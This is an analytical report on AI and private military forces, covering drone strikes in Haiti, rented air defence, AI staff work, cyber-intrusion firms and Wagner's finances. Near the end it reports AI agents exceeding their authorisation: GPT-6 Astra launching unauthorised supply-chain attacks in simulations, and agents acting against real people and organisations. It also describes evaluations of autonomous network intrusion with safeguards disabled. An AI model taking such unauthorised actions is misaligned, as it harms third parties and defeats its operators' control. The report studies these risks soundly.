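No public evidence shows that AI selected targets or steered drones in Haiti. Reports of the strikes suggest ordinary remote control. Human Rights Watch describes quadcopters armed with explosives. NewsOne reports that their operators watch live video feeds, and Il Post reports that the pilots wear goggles and see the drone's view until the explosion. The task force had little need for guidance software, though it is so secretive that it could have used some without anyone reporting it.

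The drones made more than 2,000 strikes between March 2025 and October 2026, according to the CNN investigation *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026). That is between three and four a day. If, as in the earlier example, a pilot can make ten flights a day and only 20 percent of manual flights hit their target, two pilots could do all the flying on an average day. With terminal guidance and a 70 percent hit rate, one would be enough. Busy days would need more pilots, but the saving would be trivial in a force of nearly 200 people.

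Jamming is the other main reason to pay for guidance, but it does not appear to be a major problem in Haiti. The Global Initiative reports that gang leaders responded to the drones by moving constantly, fortifying buildings, digging underground shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians. None of these measures cuts a drone's radio link. Better guidance also would not reveal who was in a shelter or separate a gang leader from the civilians around him.

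Il Post's figure of nearly nine deaths per drone, compared with about one in Ukraine, is misleading. It divides Human Rights Watch's death toll by the number of operations, but an operation can involve several drones. If operations continued at the winter's pace until October 2026, there would have been roughly 325 in all, and the same strike count would mean about six strikes per operation. Each strike would then have killed between one and two people, and the campaign's high death toll would come mostly from the number of drones rather than from unusually deadly ones.

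The drones have also been dangerous to their users and bystanders. One exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers. El Salvador sent its own military expedition with explosive drones in late October 2026, and three of its soldiers died while handling one. Terminal guidance would not have made the explosives safer to handle. In March 2026 a drone fell into the courtyard of a house in the Martissant district and seriously injured two girls, aged seven and nine.

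As far as anyone knows, people chose all the targets in Haiti and flew the drones into them. Outsiders still can't name those people. In this campaign, secrecy rather than autonomy has made it hard to say who is responsible for a strike.

### Results against the gangs

The campaign has helped the police. Prince told CNN in September 2026 that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and that faster air support had stopped this. He has an interest in saying so, but others also see progress. The UN said the same month that security operations had helped halt the gangs' expansion in Port-au-Prince and cleared some areas, including parts of downtown. Earlier, security forces occupied and then blew up a house linked to Jimmy "Barbecue" Chérizier, the spokesman of the gang coalition Viv Ansanm. The Miami Herald treated the raid as a sign of "tangible gains".

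The drones' contribution to this is hard to separate from that of the police, the army and the vigilante groups that fight alongside them. The link seems fairly direct in Kenscoff, in the hills south of the capital. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had enabled the police to take a mountain post from which they can watch people moving towards the city. Gangs had killed 164 civilians in that area in July and August.

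Still, the company is far from meeting Prince's own measure of success, which was being able to drive from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien without gangs stopping you. He aimed to free key roads within a year. Eighteen months on, CNN found gang checkpoints still blocking that route, while the danger of gunfire kept international flights away from the capital. The Miami Herald and the Global Initiative both noted that the security forces had not killed or captured any major gang leader.

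The gangs have also spread. A July report from the United Nations (2026) called the gains in the capital "partial and fragile". It described heavier attacks in the Artibonite, a farming region, and new ones in the south-east. The strikes may have pushed some gang members out of Port-au-Prince, though the gangs were already active in the Artibonite and had other reasons to seek territory there.

EO achieved more in Sierra Leone with a similar number of men, breaking the siege of Freetown in ten days. The comparison is a little unfair, since its enemy was in the bush rather than in crowded city districts. But EO also had thousands of local fighters, and infantry to follow up its air attacks. Drones can drive a gang off a street, but it takes people to hold it afterwards, and the clergyman in Haiti doubted that the police and soldiers had enough of them to stay in the districts they had retaken.

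### The defence, the critics and the lack of investigations

Fils-Aimé's government defends its wider campaign as "zero tolerance" and refuses to negotiate with the gangs. Prince told CNN that killing leaders alone does not defeat an insurgency, and that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". Some Haitians who might be expected to object have supported the strikes. The Washington Examiner's *Haiti enlists Blackwater founder Erik Prince to fight gang scourge* reports that in 2025 Pierre Espérance, a prominent human rights advocate, asked whether people should simply wait for the gangs to come and kill them.

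The critics dispute Prince's premise that this is a war. Police may use lethal force only when it is necessary and proportionate, so they cannot lawfully kill large numbers of gang members to weaken the group. Human Rights Watch says the strikes appear unlawful and some appear to be deliberate extrajudicial killings. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International refers to "probable extrajudicial executions" and asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Even if the fighting were an armed conflict, the attack on a gathering full of children would still need a justification.

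BINUH said in its report on the last quarter of 2025 that it had no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths and injuries from operations by the security forces and the company. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reported in August that the UN still knew of none. The government inaugurated two special judicial units in May, one of them for mass crimes, but three months later BINUH was still urging them to open their first investigations. Reports on the campaign do not mention compensation for the victims' families.

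Police officers face somewhat more scrutiny. The UN referred 125 cases of alleged summary executions and attempted executions from 2025 to the police inspectorate, which had completed 22 investigations by July 2026. The process is slow, but it is formal and documented. The inspectorate presumably has no authority over foreign contractors.

At a US House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Colonel Justin Gorkowski of the Defense Department called the task force "a tremendous partner" and said that its strikes were becoming more discriminating. Morland (2026), in *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*, reports that Gorkowski was unaware of specific civilian death tolls, while a State Department witness said the government relied on human rights organisations for those figures. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Democrat, responded to Gorkowski by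 citing the numbers of children and other civilians killed, and promised further oversight.

The UN's later figures partly support Gorkowski, since drones killed or injured 69 residents in the first quarter and nine in the second. But casualties from all security operations also fell, from about 1,600 to more than 800. The number of drone strikes in each quarter is not public, so the drones may have become more accurate, or the task force may have used them less.

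Gorkowski also said an officer from the task force would join the joint operations centre of the Gang Suppression Force, the UN-backed international mission in Haiti. Earlier that month, the mission had said it coordinated only with Haiti's police and armed forces. A UN support office had set up the mission's headquarters, so an officer from a unit that UN investigators have criticised would join a centre that the UN helped to build.

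### Air defence as a service

Prince's newer business is much more closely tied to AI but much less developed. On 21 August 2026 Swarmer announced a partnership with Vectus Air Defense Systems and an investment in it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Swarmer teams up with Vectus Air Defense Systems*. The new company offers "air defence as a service". SecurityWorldMarket's *Swarmer & Air Defense Systems agree equity investment partnership* describes a multi-year contract under which the company would design a layered defence for a government or critical infrastructure operator, supply the equipment and staff, then run and maintain it.

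The customer would pay through software subscriptions, according to Harici's *Blackwater founder Erik Prince creates air defence venture with Kyiv*, which summarises the Financial Times. The article also reports that the company presents this model as cheaper than using Patriot-type missiles against inexpensive drones. The partner is a Texas-based company with Ukrainian origins, not the government in Kyiv as the headline might suggest.

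Vectus plans to assemble its systems largely from other firms' products. According to Pitsuriak's *“Blackwater” founder Eric Prince and Ukrainian “Swarmer” launch air defense company*, it intends to use technology from the United States, Ukraine, Israel and other allied countries, including jammers, guns and interceptors that armed forces already use in Ukraine and the Middle East. It also plans to work with Swarmer on swarms of interceptor drones. The announcement describes plans and does not show that Vectus has installed anything.

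Swarmer says its software, which lets one operator control several drones, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. UNITED24 Media reports that the company is also offering the Pentagon and NATO countries a product called Killbox, which lets drones find and strike targets by themselves within a set zone. A "supported" mission was not necessarily a swarm attack or an autonomous one, so the total is weak evidence of how often these more advanced functions have worked.

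The two companies have close ties. Root Nation's *Blackwater Founder Erik Prince Joins Ukrainian Drone Software Startup* reports that Swarmer's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission name Prince as the non-executive chairman of its board. Webull's *Swarmer Announces Strategic Partnership* identifies him as the founder of Vectus Air Defense Systems. Swarmer now owns 20 percent of that company, according to the Defense Tech Newsletter. The investment gives Vectus access to swarm software, but it is weak evidence of independent confidence in the venture because Swarmer's own chairman founded the company.

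Swarm software could be far more useful here than in Haiti. The task force chooses when to attack and averages a few strikes a day, whereas a defender has to respond whenever the enemy attacks, often with many drones at once. If 50 attack drones arrive together and each interceptor needs its own pilot, the defender must have 50 pilots ready, most of whom will be idle on a quiet night. If one operator could direct five interceptors, ten operators would be enough. A private company would have a strong reason to want this, because it has to pay its staff whether or not anyone attacks.

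If it worked, the service would also provide the network of sensors and command posts that interceptors depend on and that private forces usually lack. A small state could then rent air defences that it had neither the money nor the specialists to build, but it would depend heavily on the supplier. When EO left Sierra Leone, the government at least kept the soldiers the company had trained. A government that rented its air defence could lose the equipment, crews and software on the day the contract ended.

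## Planning, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations

Any force of more than a few people needs staff work: intelligence, planning, supply and communications. AI can now do parts of all four, though most of the evidence comes from state militaries. Among specialist tasks, the evidence is strongest for breaking into computer networks.

### What a staff does

The jobs depend on one another. If intelligence officers locate a rebel camp two days' drive away, planners decide how many people to send, by which road and with what support. Supply officers work out what the force will use. Two hundred people who each drink five litres a day need ten tonnes of water for a ten-day operation, in addition to fuel and ammunition. Signallers give every unit a radio frequency and a backup. If the camp moves or a truck breaks down, the staff may have to redo most of this overnight.

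Officers learn staff work through years of courses and exercises, mostly at a state's expense. Executive Outcomes (EO) employed army veterans but still shared a headquarters with the government's army in Sierra Leone. A company can compete for scarce former officers or borrow a state's staff, which makes it dependent on that state's goodwill. Software that did staff work well would reduce the company's need for both.

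### What the software does, task by task

Someone has to check the result whether a decision-support system only makes a recommendation or an AI agent also acts on it, and the check differs from task to task.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must check | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image analysis | New and older commercial images of a place | Marked vehicles, buildings and changes | The age of the image, and whether another source agrees | The vehicles have already left |
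| Drone video analysis | Hours of footage | Short clips and counts of people or vehicles | Who the people are | The software mistakes a tool for a rifle |
| Translation | Intercepted speech, messages, documents | A translation or summary | Names, places, numbers and slang | A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning |
| Maintenance | Hours of use, sensor readings, repair records | A forecast of which part will fail | The part itself | Too few records to support the forecast |
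| Route planning | Maps, road conditions, reports of attacks | A route and timetable | Whether the reports are recent | The route runs into a new checkpoint |
| Operational planning | The aim, the terrain, estimates of both sides' forces | Several possible plans | Whether the force has the people, fuel and time | A plan nobody can carry out |

Commercial satellites give private forces images that few states had when EO was fighting. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial images with classified intelligence before it liberated Kherson. A private company could buy the same images, but it would need a government to share the classified intelligence.

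Video analysis software saves people from watching hours of empty road, but it also produces false alarms, which matter most when the target is rare. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a city and 20 of them carry gunmen. If the software spots 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it will raise 19 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be right, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 95 percent detection rate. A trained analyst would take a second look at a flagged vehicle, but a contractor with no intelligence background might treat it as a target.

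Machine translation could help in Haiti, where Salvadoran contractors have been training police who mostly speak Haitian Creole. But a translation can read equally well whether the original audio was clear or the software was guessing through static. Staff officers handle the same problem in human reports by grading each source's reliability, and someone would have to grade the software's reliability too.

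Maintenance forecasts suit large fleets better than small ones. The three helicopters that EO flew in Sierra Leone would not have broken down often enough to produce much training data, so a company like EO would need repair records from the manufacturer or a large air force. Even with a good forecast, it would still have to obtain the spare parts. A company with cheap drones could collect plenty of data but might find it simpler to throw the broken ones away.

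Route-planning software gives each stretch of road a score, such as the driving time plus a penalty for danger, and picks the route with the lowest total. For example, one road might take six hours with a 10 percent chance of ambush, and another nine hours with a 1 percent chance. If P is the penalty for an ambush, measured in hours, the faster road scores 6 + 0.10P and the slower one 9 + 0.01P, so the software picks the slower road only if P is above about 33 hours. The software can calculate the totals, but a person has to decide how many hours of delay avoiding an ambush is worth, and the people in the trucks may disagree with whoever sets that number. The 10 percent is also an estimate, and it could be out of date within hours in Haiti, where gangs put checkpoints on the main roads.

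A language model can write a convincing plan for a whole operation in minutes, but the plan might call for six trucks when the force has four, or leave out the ten tonnes of water it needs. Ordinary software can catch such mistakes if someone has entered an accurate inventory. A plan that relies on allies who don't turn up is harder to catch. Executive Outcomes (EO) fought alongside several thousand militiamen in Sierra Leone, and had to know them to judge what they would do.

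### Tests, field use and private firms

Militaries used computers to plan logistics long before today's AI. According to the Belfer Center, the US military developed a program called DART in the late 1980s to organise the transport of people and supplies, and used it in war in the 1990s. General-purpose models can now handle text, images and speech, so a staff no longer needs a separate program for every task.

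The Belfer Center lists wargaming, maintenance forecasts and logistics among current military uses. It expects AI models to speed up wargames and reduce the number of analysts needed to write them, but it gives no figures. It also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to generate military simulations autonomously. This was an experiment, and generating a simulation is much easier than predicting how a battle will go.

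The use of AI in the field is better established in intelligence and targeting. The Belfer Center describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, as tools for high-precision targeting, but it gives no error rates to support that description. Israel also has large intelligence services to supply these systems with data and check their output, and a private company with the same software would have much less data to give it.

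Cyber tests provide firmer numbers on whether AI can carry out a long plan. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish it. This shows that a model can keep to a plan over many steps and recover when some of them fail. But an agent in a computer network can usually find out within seconds whether a step has worked and try another way, which a convoy that has taken the wrong road can't do.

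Evidence about private firms is much thinner. Colonnello, Iynedjian and Touray (2025), in *Developing Guidance on The Responsible Use of Drones by Private Security Companies*, list many ways in which these companies use drones, including patrols, mapping, crowd control and border surveillance. They also found that no study had yet looked specifically at drone use by private security companies, as distinct from private military ones. Since researchers have barely studied the drones, claims about how companies use AI in their offices deserve even more caution. A useful study would compare companies before and after they adopted AI planning software, measuring how many planners they employed, how long planning took and how often the plans worked.

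Veterans may bring AI methods to the private military companies that hire them. Raphael Parens and Christopher Faulkner, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, point out that veterans on both sides of the war in Ukraine have used AI to speed up targeting, logistics and battlefield decisions. They say the market for such veterans is already growing. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the demand they describe also covers information operations and long-range attacks. If they are right, AI may change which veterans a company wants to hire more than how many.

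The savings in pay would probably be modest. If 20 people in a force of 200 do staff work and software halves that number, the force shrinks by 5 percent. The bigger gain would be that the remaining ten could search a week of drone video or read a thousand intercepted messages, which a small company could not otherwise attempt.

### Access to the models

A private force can get AI from a commercial developer or a defence contractor, or download it. The Belfer Center reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI have removed their initial bans on military use of their models, which lets smaller states license models they could not afford to build. Commercial developers still set usage rules, and a company with a government contract probably has a better chance of keeping its account than a militia does.

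Defence software such as Palantir's is sold mainly to governments. A private force might use it through a government client, much as Executive Outcomes flew Sierra Leone's gunship, but would lose access when the contract ended. Some forces have no government client. Malhama Tactical, which NDU Press (2019) described as a company that trained and armed only jihadist groups, could hardly have bought such software from an American supplier.

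Such a group could download an open-weight model instead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. The institute warns against applying these results to other abilities, so open-weight models might be further behind in planning or translation, or not behind at all.

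Price is only a minor obstacle. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the test, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a force that wanted to keep its work private would have to rent or buy its own hardware. GLM-5.2 also stalled at around step 11 of 32, so its cheaper run completed only about a third of the attack. Later that month, the institute and its American counterpart found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

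### Companies that own the drones and the data

RUSI's *From Drones to Data*, a 2025 commentary by Joana de Deus Pereira, argues that private military and security companies are changing from suppliers of manpower into systems integrators. An integrator combines drones, jamming, software and data from different sources into a service that a client can use immediately. The client then depends on whoever owns the system and the video and flight records it produces. Pereira thinks this makes responsibility harder to trace, because a contractor that owns the equipment and data can become essential to an operation without formally commanding it.

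In the commentary, Pereira uses Vectus Global as an example, describing a company that bundles drones, surveillance and logistics and that reportedly wanted Ukrainian drone makers as partners. Its plan to help collect taxes would take it further into the work of government. Its sister company has since offered air defence by subscription, which fits the argument even better because the client would rent a complete system, but that system is still only planned. Vectus's paid work in Haiti has mainly involved supplying personnel and small armed drones, which is closer to the older model.

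Bundling isn't new either, since EO brought its own aircraft and planners to Sierra Leone, but EO had no data that could improve its next product. The role of data is the more original part of Pereira's argument, though private forces do not yet have an advantage in volume. By October 2026 the whole campaign in Haiti had produced only about 0.25% as many drone strikes as Ukraine recorded on video in 2025. Footage of strikes in a crowded city may be unusual enough to have some value, but it is unclear whether Vectus or the Haitian government owns it.

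Pereira also acknowledges that most drone and AI programmes in Ukraine are still tied to state money or procurement, and that Kyiv treats its battlefield data as a strategic asset. States therefore still control much of what an integrator needs. Pereira says companies now use AI video analysis in routine operations, but does not measure how many do so or how well it works. The warning about dependence would also apply without AI, because a government that has given up its own pilots and mechanics would find it hard to dismiss a contractor even if every drone were flown by hand.

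### The market in intrusion

Some companies sell access to other people's computers and phones. Critics often call them cyber mercenaries, although most of their staff work away from battlefields and would not meet the legal definition of a mercenary. Many sell tools and let the client choose the targets. Gamma International, a British-German company, sold a surveillance package called FinFisher, and its Italian rival Hacking Team sold Remote Control System. Both said their products were for defensive purposes, but an article in Small Wars Journal finds overwhelming evidence that they were used offensively, routinely against civil society.

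Pereira uses "cyber mercenary" more broadly, to cover groups that act for a state for money or out of conviction. Her examples of Russian-aligned groups include Killnet and Sandworm. Sandworm is a doubtful example because the US and British governments have identified it as a unit of Russian military intelligence, which would make its members soldiers. On the Ukrainian side, the volunteer IT Army has attacked Russian systems. Spyware companies and volunteers who flood websites with traffic have little in common, so rules written for one would probably not cover the other.

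Spyware that needs a skilled operator is useful only to a client who has one. An AI agent can supply some of that skill, so a client could buy the whole operation, not just the tool, from a smaller company, or try to do without the company. The UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries is preparing a report on the technology that mercenaries and private military companies use. *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026), by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, warns that states' reliance on private firms for digital operations still poses significant obstacles to compliance with human rights law.

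### American companies in offensive operations

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that will let American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers secretly entering systems to collect information, and disrupting or destroying systems and data. A company can propose a target using information from private clients or public agencies. A director from the Justice Department and another from the Department of Homeland Security must review each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

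Companies have to pass vetting and a review at least once a year. The departments can also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. If a company finds that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for example by entering an American's computer, it must stop and report the breach.

Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (2026) calls the policy "privateering for the digital age". The comparison partly fits, since privateers were private shipowners whom a government licensed to attack enemy vessels, and they too had to post bonds. But unlike privateers, who chose their own targets and made their money from what they captured, the American companies need approval for every operation, and the published order gives them no share of any money they recover. The companies may still have a commercial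 reason to find targets, since they can sign contracts with the businesses whose information they use.

One definition in the order could draw these companies into conflicts with foreign proxies. The order excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but a group counts as neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Hackers who steal for themselves and sometimes work for a foreign state could therefore qualify as targets. Unlike in a typical proxy arrangement, the United States would have trouble denying its part in such an operation, because an official would have approved it in writing.

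Much depends on rules that the order left for later. CSIS judged in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the order lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeds. Chertoff (2026) wrote in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the program raises novel questions for participating companies. The directors had 60 days to write the procedures and have until early February 2027 to produce their first status report.

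The order directs the government to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, but it sets no specific limits on AI agents. One written approval could therefore cover an operation in which an agent takes thousands of steps. The official who signed the approval would have reviewed the plan but not most of the agent's actions.

### The Zero Energy test

The best current evidence of what such an agent can do comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it stronger defences than its earlier networks and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help.

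Attacking a simulated network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models also did original security research during the test, which the institute had not seen before on its simulated networks.

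The test conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore does not show that a model could enter a defended company from outside and stay hidden, though the institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

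Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a separate, harder set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories. The improvement is large, but a client paying for an attack on a hard target would still have seen it fail more often than succeed.

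For a private force, $168 is a trivial expense, about a seventh of what Blackwater billed for one guard for one day. But it buys only an attempt at one part of an operation. Someone still has to choose a target, gain initial access, avoid the defenders and know what to do with whatever the agent finds. A small criminal group may have none of these skills, while an established hacking company already has them and could use agents to take on more work with the same staff.

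Access is a further obstacle, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had and reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar cyber abilities would appear between March and June 2027. That is only a rough guide, because the institute cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that closed models have made since April. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

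Companies that hire out AI agents would also have to keep them within their orders. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. In another of the institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute knew which agents it was running and could investigate what they had done, but the victim of a hired agent would have to work out who had sent it. The company might not know that its agent had attacked anyone other than the assigned target.

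## Paying for and supplying a private force

An AI agent can attempt a network intrusion for $168, but a private force still spends about as much on wages, fuel and explosives as it did before AI. Executive Outcomes (EO) beat its enemy in Sierra Leone but collected less than half of what it was owed. AI would make such a force easier to sustain only if it brought in money or supplies the force could not otherwise get, or reduced what the force needed.

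### Who pays

States pay for most mercenary activity, according to *Trends and challenges in the financing of mercenaries and related actors* (2024), a report by the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries. States cover recruitment, travel and wages, and lend military aircraft and bases. The state that pays is not always the one where the force fights. A 2025 RUSI paper on Wagner's finances notes that the United Arab Emirates allegedly paid for the group's contract in Libya. Companies sometimes pay too, as the oil firm Ranger reportedly did for Executive Outcomes' work in Angola.

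A government without cash can pay a private force with a concession, which is the right to run a mine or an oil field and sell its output. The Working Group describes forces that provide security in return for exclusive mining rights, often through third-party companies. The government pays nothing up front. The force takes on the risks of a mining business, because it has to find equipment, workers and a buyer while also holding the ground. It also gains a reason to stay near the mine, whether or not that helps to end the war.

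Some armed groups fund themselves by seizing mines. According to *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), the M23 movement, widely seen as a proxy of Rwanda, controls the lucrative Rubaya mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The mines produce coltan, an ore whose metal is used in electronics. Behalal calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward", so in this case the proxy helps to pay its patron. M23 also collects its own taxes, as do the Wazalendo, local militias that fight it on the government's behalf. The Congolese government has also hired private companies, and Erik Prince has a contract with its finance ministry. Many of these companies break no law, but Behalal argues that outsourced security drives the violence because so many of those involved profit from it.

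Crime is another source of income. The Working Group lists methamphetamine, arms sales on hidden online markets and ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. It also received an account of former mercenaries who used vehicles and weapons from their service to raid convoys carrying drugs or gold. The group has tied proxy forces to mineral trafficking, according to JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of ‘proxy actors’ in both war and peacetime* (2025). Its August 2026 report to the General Assembly, A/81/340, covers mercenaries and private military companies in organised crime and illicit networks.

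### Wagner's income

Days after Wagner's mutiny in June 2023, President Putin said that the state had "fully funded" the group. He gave two sums for the year from May 2022, one for pay and bonuses and a larger one for insurance, according to Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*. Meduza's *Putin says Wagner Group was ‘fully financed’ by Russian government* (2023) adds that Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, earned 80 billion rubles from state food contracts. The three sums total about $3.25 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. The food money went to Prigozhin's catering business, so it was not necessarily income for Wagner. Putin also had a motive to emphasize the state's payments, since Prigozhin had just turned against it.

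Wagner's income from oil and minerals is much harder to establish. The Financial Times used the accounts of Prigozhin's resource companies to add up what they had earned in the four years before the invasion of Ukraine (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *FT*, 2023). The total included M Invest, a Sudanese gold-mining company, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Wagner's Head "earned" US$250 million since 2018* (2023) gives its sales. *The Blood Gold Report*, a December 2023 investigation summarised by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, gives a much higher figure. It estimates how much African gold Russia had obtained since the invasion, and The Atlas News reports its monthly figure.

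| What it measures | Total | Average per month | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State spending on Wagner's pay and bonuses, May 2022 to May 2023 | $1.01 billion | $84 million | Putin's statement | Meduza |
| State spending on insurance for its fighters, same period | $1.29 billion | $108 million | Putin's statement | Meduza |
| Earnings of Prigozhin's resource companies over four years | Over $250 million | $5 million | Company accounts | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
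| Sales of M Invest in the year after US sanctions | $2.6 million | $0.2 million | Company accounts | Ukrainska Pravda |
| African gold obtained by Russia from February 2022 | Over $2.5 billion | $114 million | Estimate | The Atlas News |

The traced money came largely from Syrian oil. One company, Evro Polis, made a net profit of $90 million in 2020, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Prigozhin's other operations were far smaller, so the gap between the gold reporters traced and the later estimate is even wider than it appears from the totals.

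The two figures differ partly because they cover different years and because smuggled gold would not appear in a company's accounts. The estimate also counts the value of the gold, not the profit. It puts output at Ndassima, the largest gold mine in the Central African Republic, at $290 million a year, but the operator has to pay for machinery, fuel and guards out of that. RUSI's *Wagner's Business Model in Syria and Africa* found that some deployments lost money and others barely made any, while those in Syria and the Central African Republic were very profitable. Large gold profits are therefore plausible in the Central African Republic but can't be assumed in other countries.

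Transparency International Russia's *Wagner's Africa Gold Trade* (2025) also gives a total of $2.5 billion since the invasion, although a year and a half had passed since the earlier estimate. At $114 million a month, the total would have reached about $4.5 billion by then. The later figure is probably the old estimate repeated, so it does not confirm the first one.

Even at the high estimate, the gold would not have paid for Wagner's war in Ukraine. If Wagner had received all of it and mining had cost nothing, it would have covered about 60 percent of the pay and insurance, leaving nothing for weapons. The traced $250 million would have covered three months' pay. Gold could more easily have supported the African deployments, which were much smaller. Their successor, Africa Corps, depends on Moscow more directly because its personnel have contracts with the Russian state, according to the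 UK government's *UN Human Rights Council 60*.

### From the mine to the bank

Wagner had to sell its gold before it could use the proceeds to pay for a force, and it could not easily sell under its own name. According to the US State Department, as reported in a Russian article translated by East View Press (2023), it used a chain of companies. Midas, a company in the Central African Republic, was key to financing Wagner's operations there. Another local company, Diamville, bought gold and diamonds, and a distributor in Dubai and a Russian firm helped to sell them. Front companies like these are meant to hide who is behind a deal. Smugglers can also mix the gold with legally mined gold. Once a refiner has melted the two together, the paperwork is almost the only evidence of where the gold came from.

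Banks have a better view of the payments. C4ADS's *Unearthed* (2024), an investigation of Wagner's early mining in Sudan and the Central African Republic, found that intermediary banks and shipping companies were crucial links to the world economy. An intermediary bank passes money between two banks that have no direct relationship, so a payment from Sudan to China may go through a bank in New York. That bank sees the names and the amount, and American authorities can demand its records. Customs officers see the cargo and its declared origin. Neither sees the whole deal, and banks can't see cash until someone deposits it. The Working Group also reports that sanctioned banks have sent money directly to the national bank of a friendly state, where outsiders see even less.

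Sanctions can disrupt such a network, but its owners can replace the companies. In 2018 Prigozhin hired a Russian law firm to coordinate his front companies under the name "Project Shakespeare", according to another Babel report on a Financial Times investigation, and the network added new companies as sanctions followed. New America's *Targeting the Wagner Group* describes American officials as often struggling to keep up. Mercury, a Prigozhin company in the Syrian oil business, sold $67 million of products in the three years before the EU sanctioned it and declared no revenue afterwards. Sanctions may have ended the trade, or it may have moved to another company. In a December 2023 Michigan Public interview about *The Blood Gold Report*, the guest said that Wagner was finding it harder to get money out of Africa, and called for sanctions on the governments that hired it.

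### Donations and crypto-assets

Crypto-assets such as Bitcoin let people send money without a bank, and their value to private forces is easier to measure than gold's. According to the Working Group, one mercenary group raised more than $144,000 in an online drive. On one platform, investigators identified hundreds of crypto wallets that collected $4 million for mercenaries and related actors in three months. Some donors did not know whom they were funding, because fundraisers posed as charities or as supporters of the regular army.

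The sums are public because most crypto-assets record every transaction on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. The ledger lists wallet addresses instead of names. Investigators follow the money between addresses until it reaches an exchange, a business that swaps crypto-assets for ordinary money and may know who its customers are. In the $144,000 case, investigators traced the transfers and found that many donors had used cards from a sanctioned bank. The group emptied and abandoned each wallet within a few months, but its past transactions stayed on the ledger.

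### What AI changes in the money trail

AI can help both the people who hide a transaction and the people who look for it.

| Step | Who can see it | How AI could help hide it | How AI could help find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a front company | Registries, the company's bank | Faster filings, forged identities | Linking companies that share owners, addresses or lawyers |
| Paying a supplier | Banks | Plausible invoices and contracts | Flagging payments that do not fit the business |
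| Exporting gold | Customs, refiners | Forged certificates of origin | Comparing exports with what a mine can produce |
| Moving crypto-assets | Exchanges, anyone reading the ledger | Automated trades across many wallets | Grouping wallets that one person controls |
| Buying drone parts | Sellers, couriers, customs | Convincing answers to a seller's questions | Connecting small orders from the same buyer |

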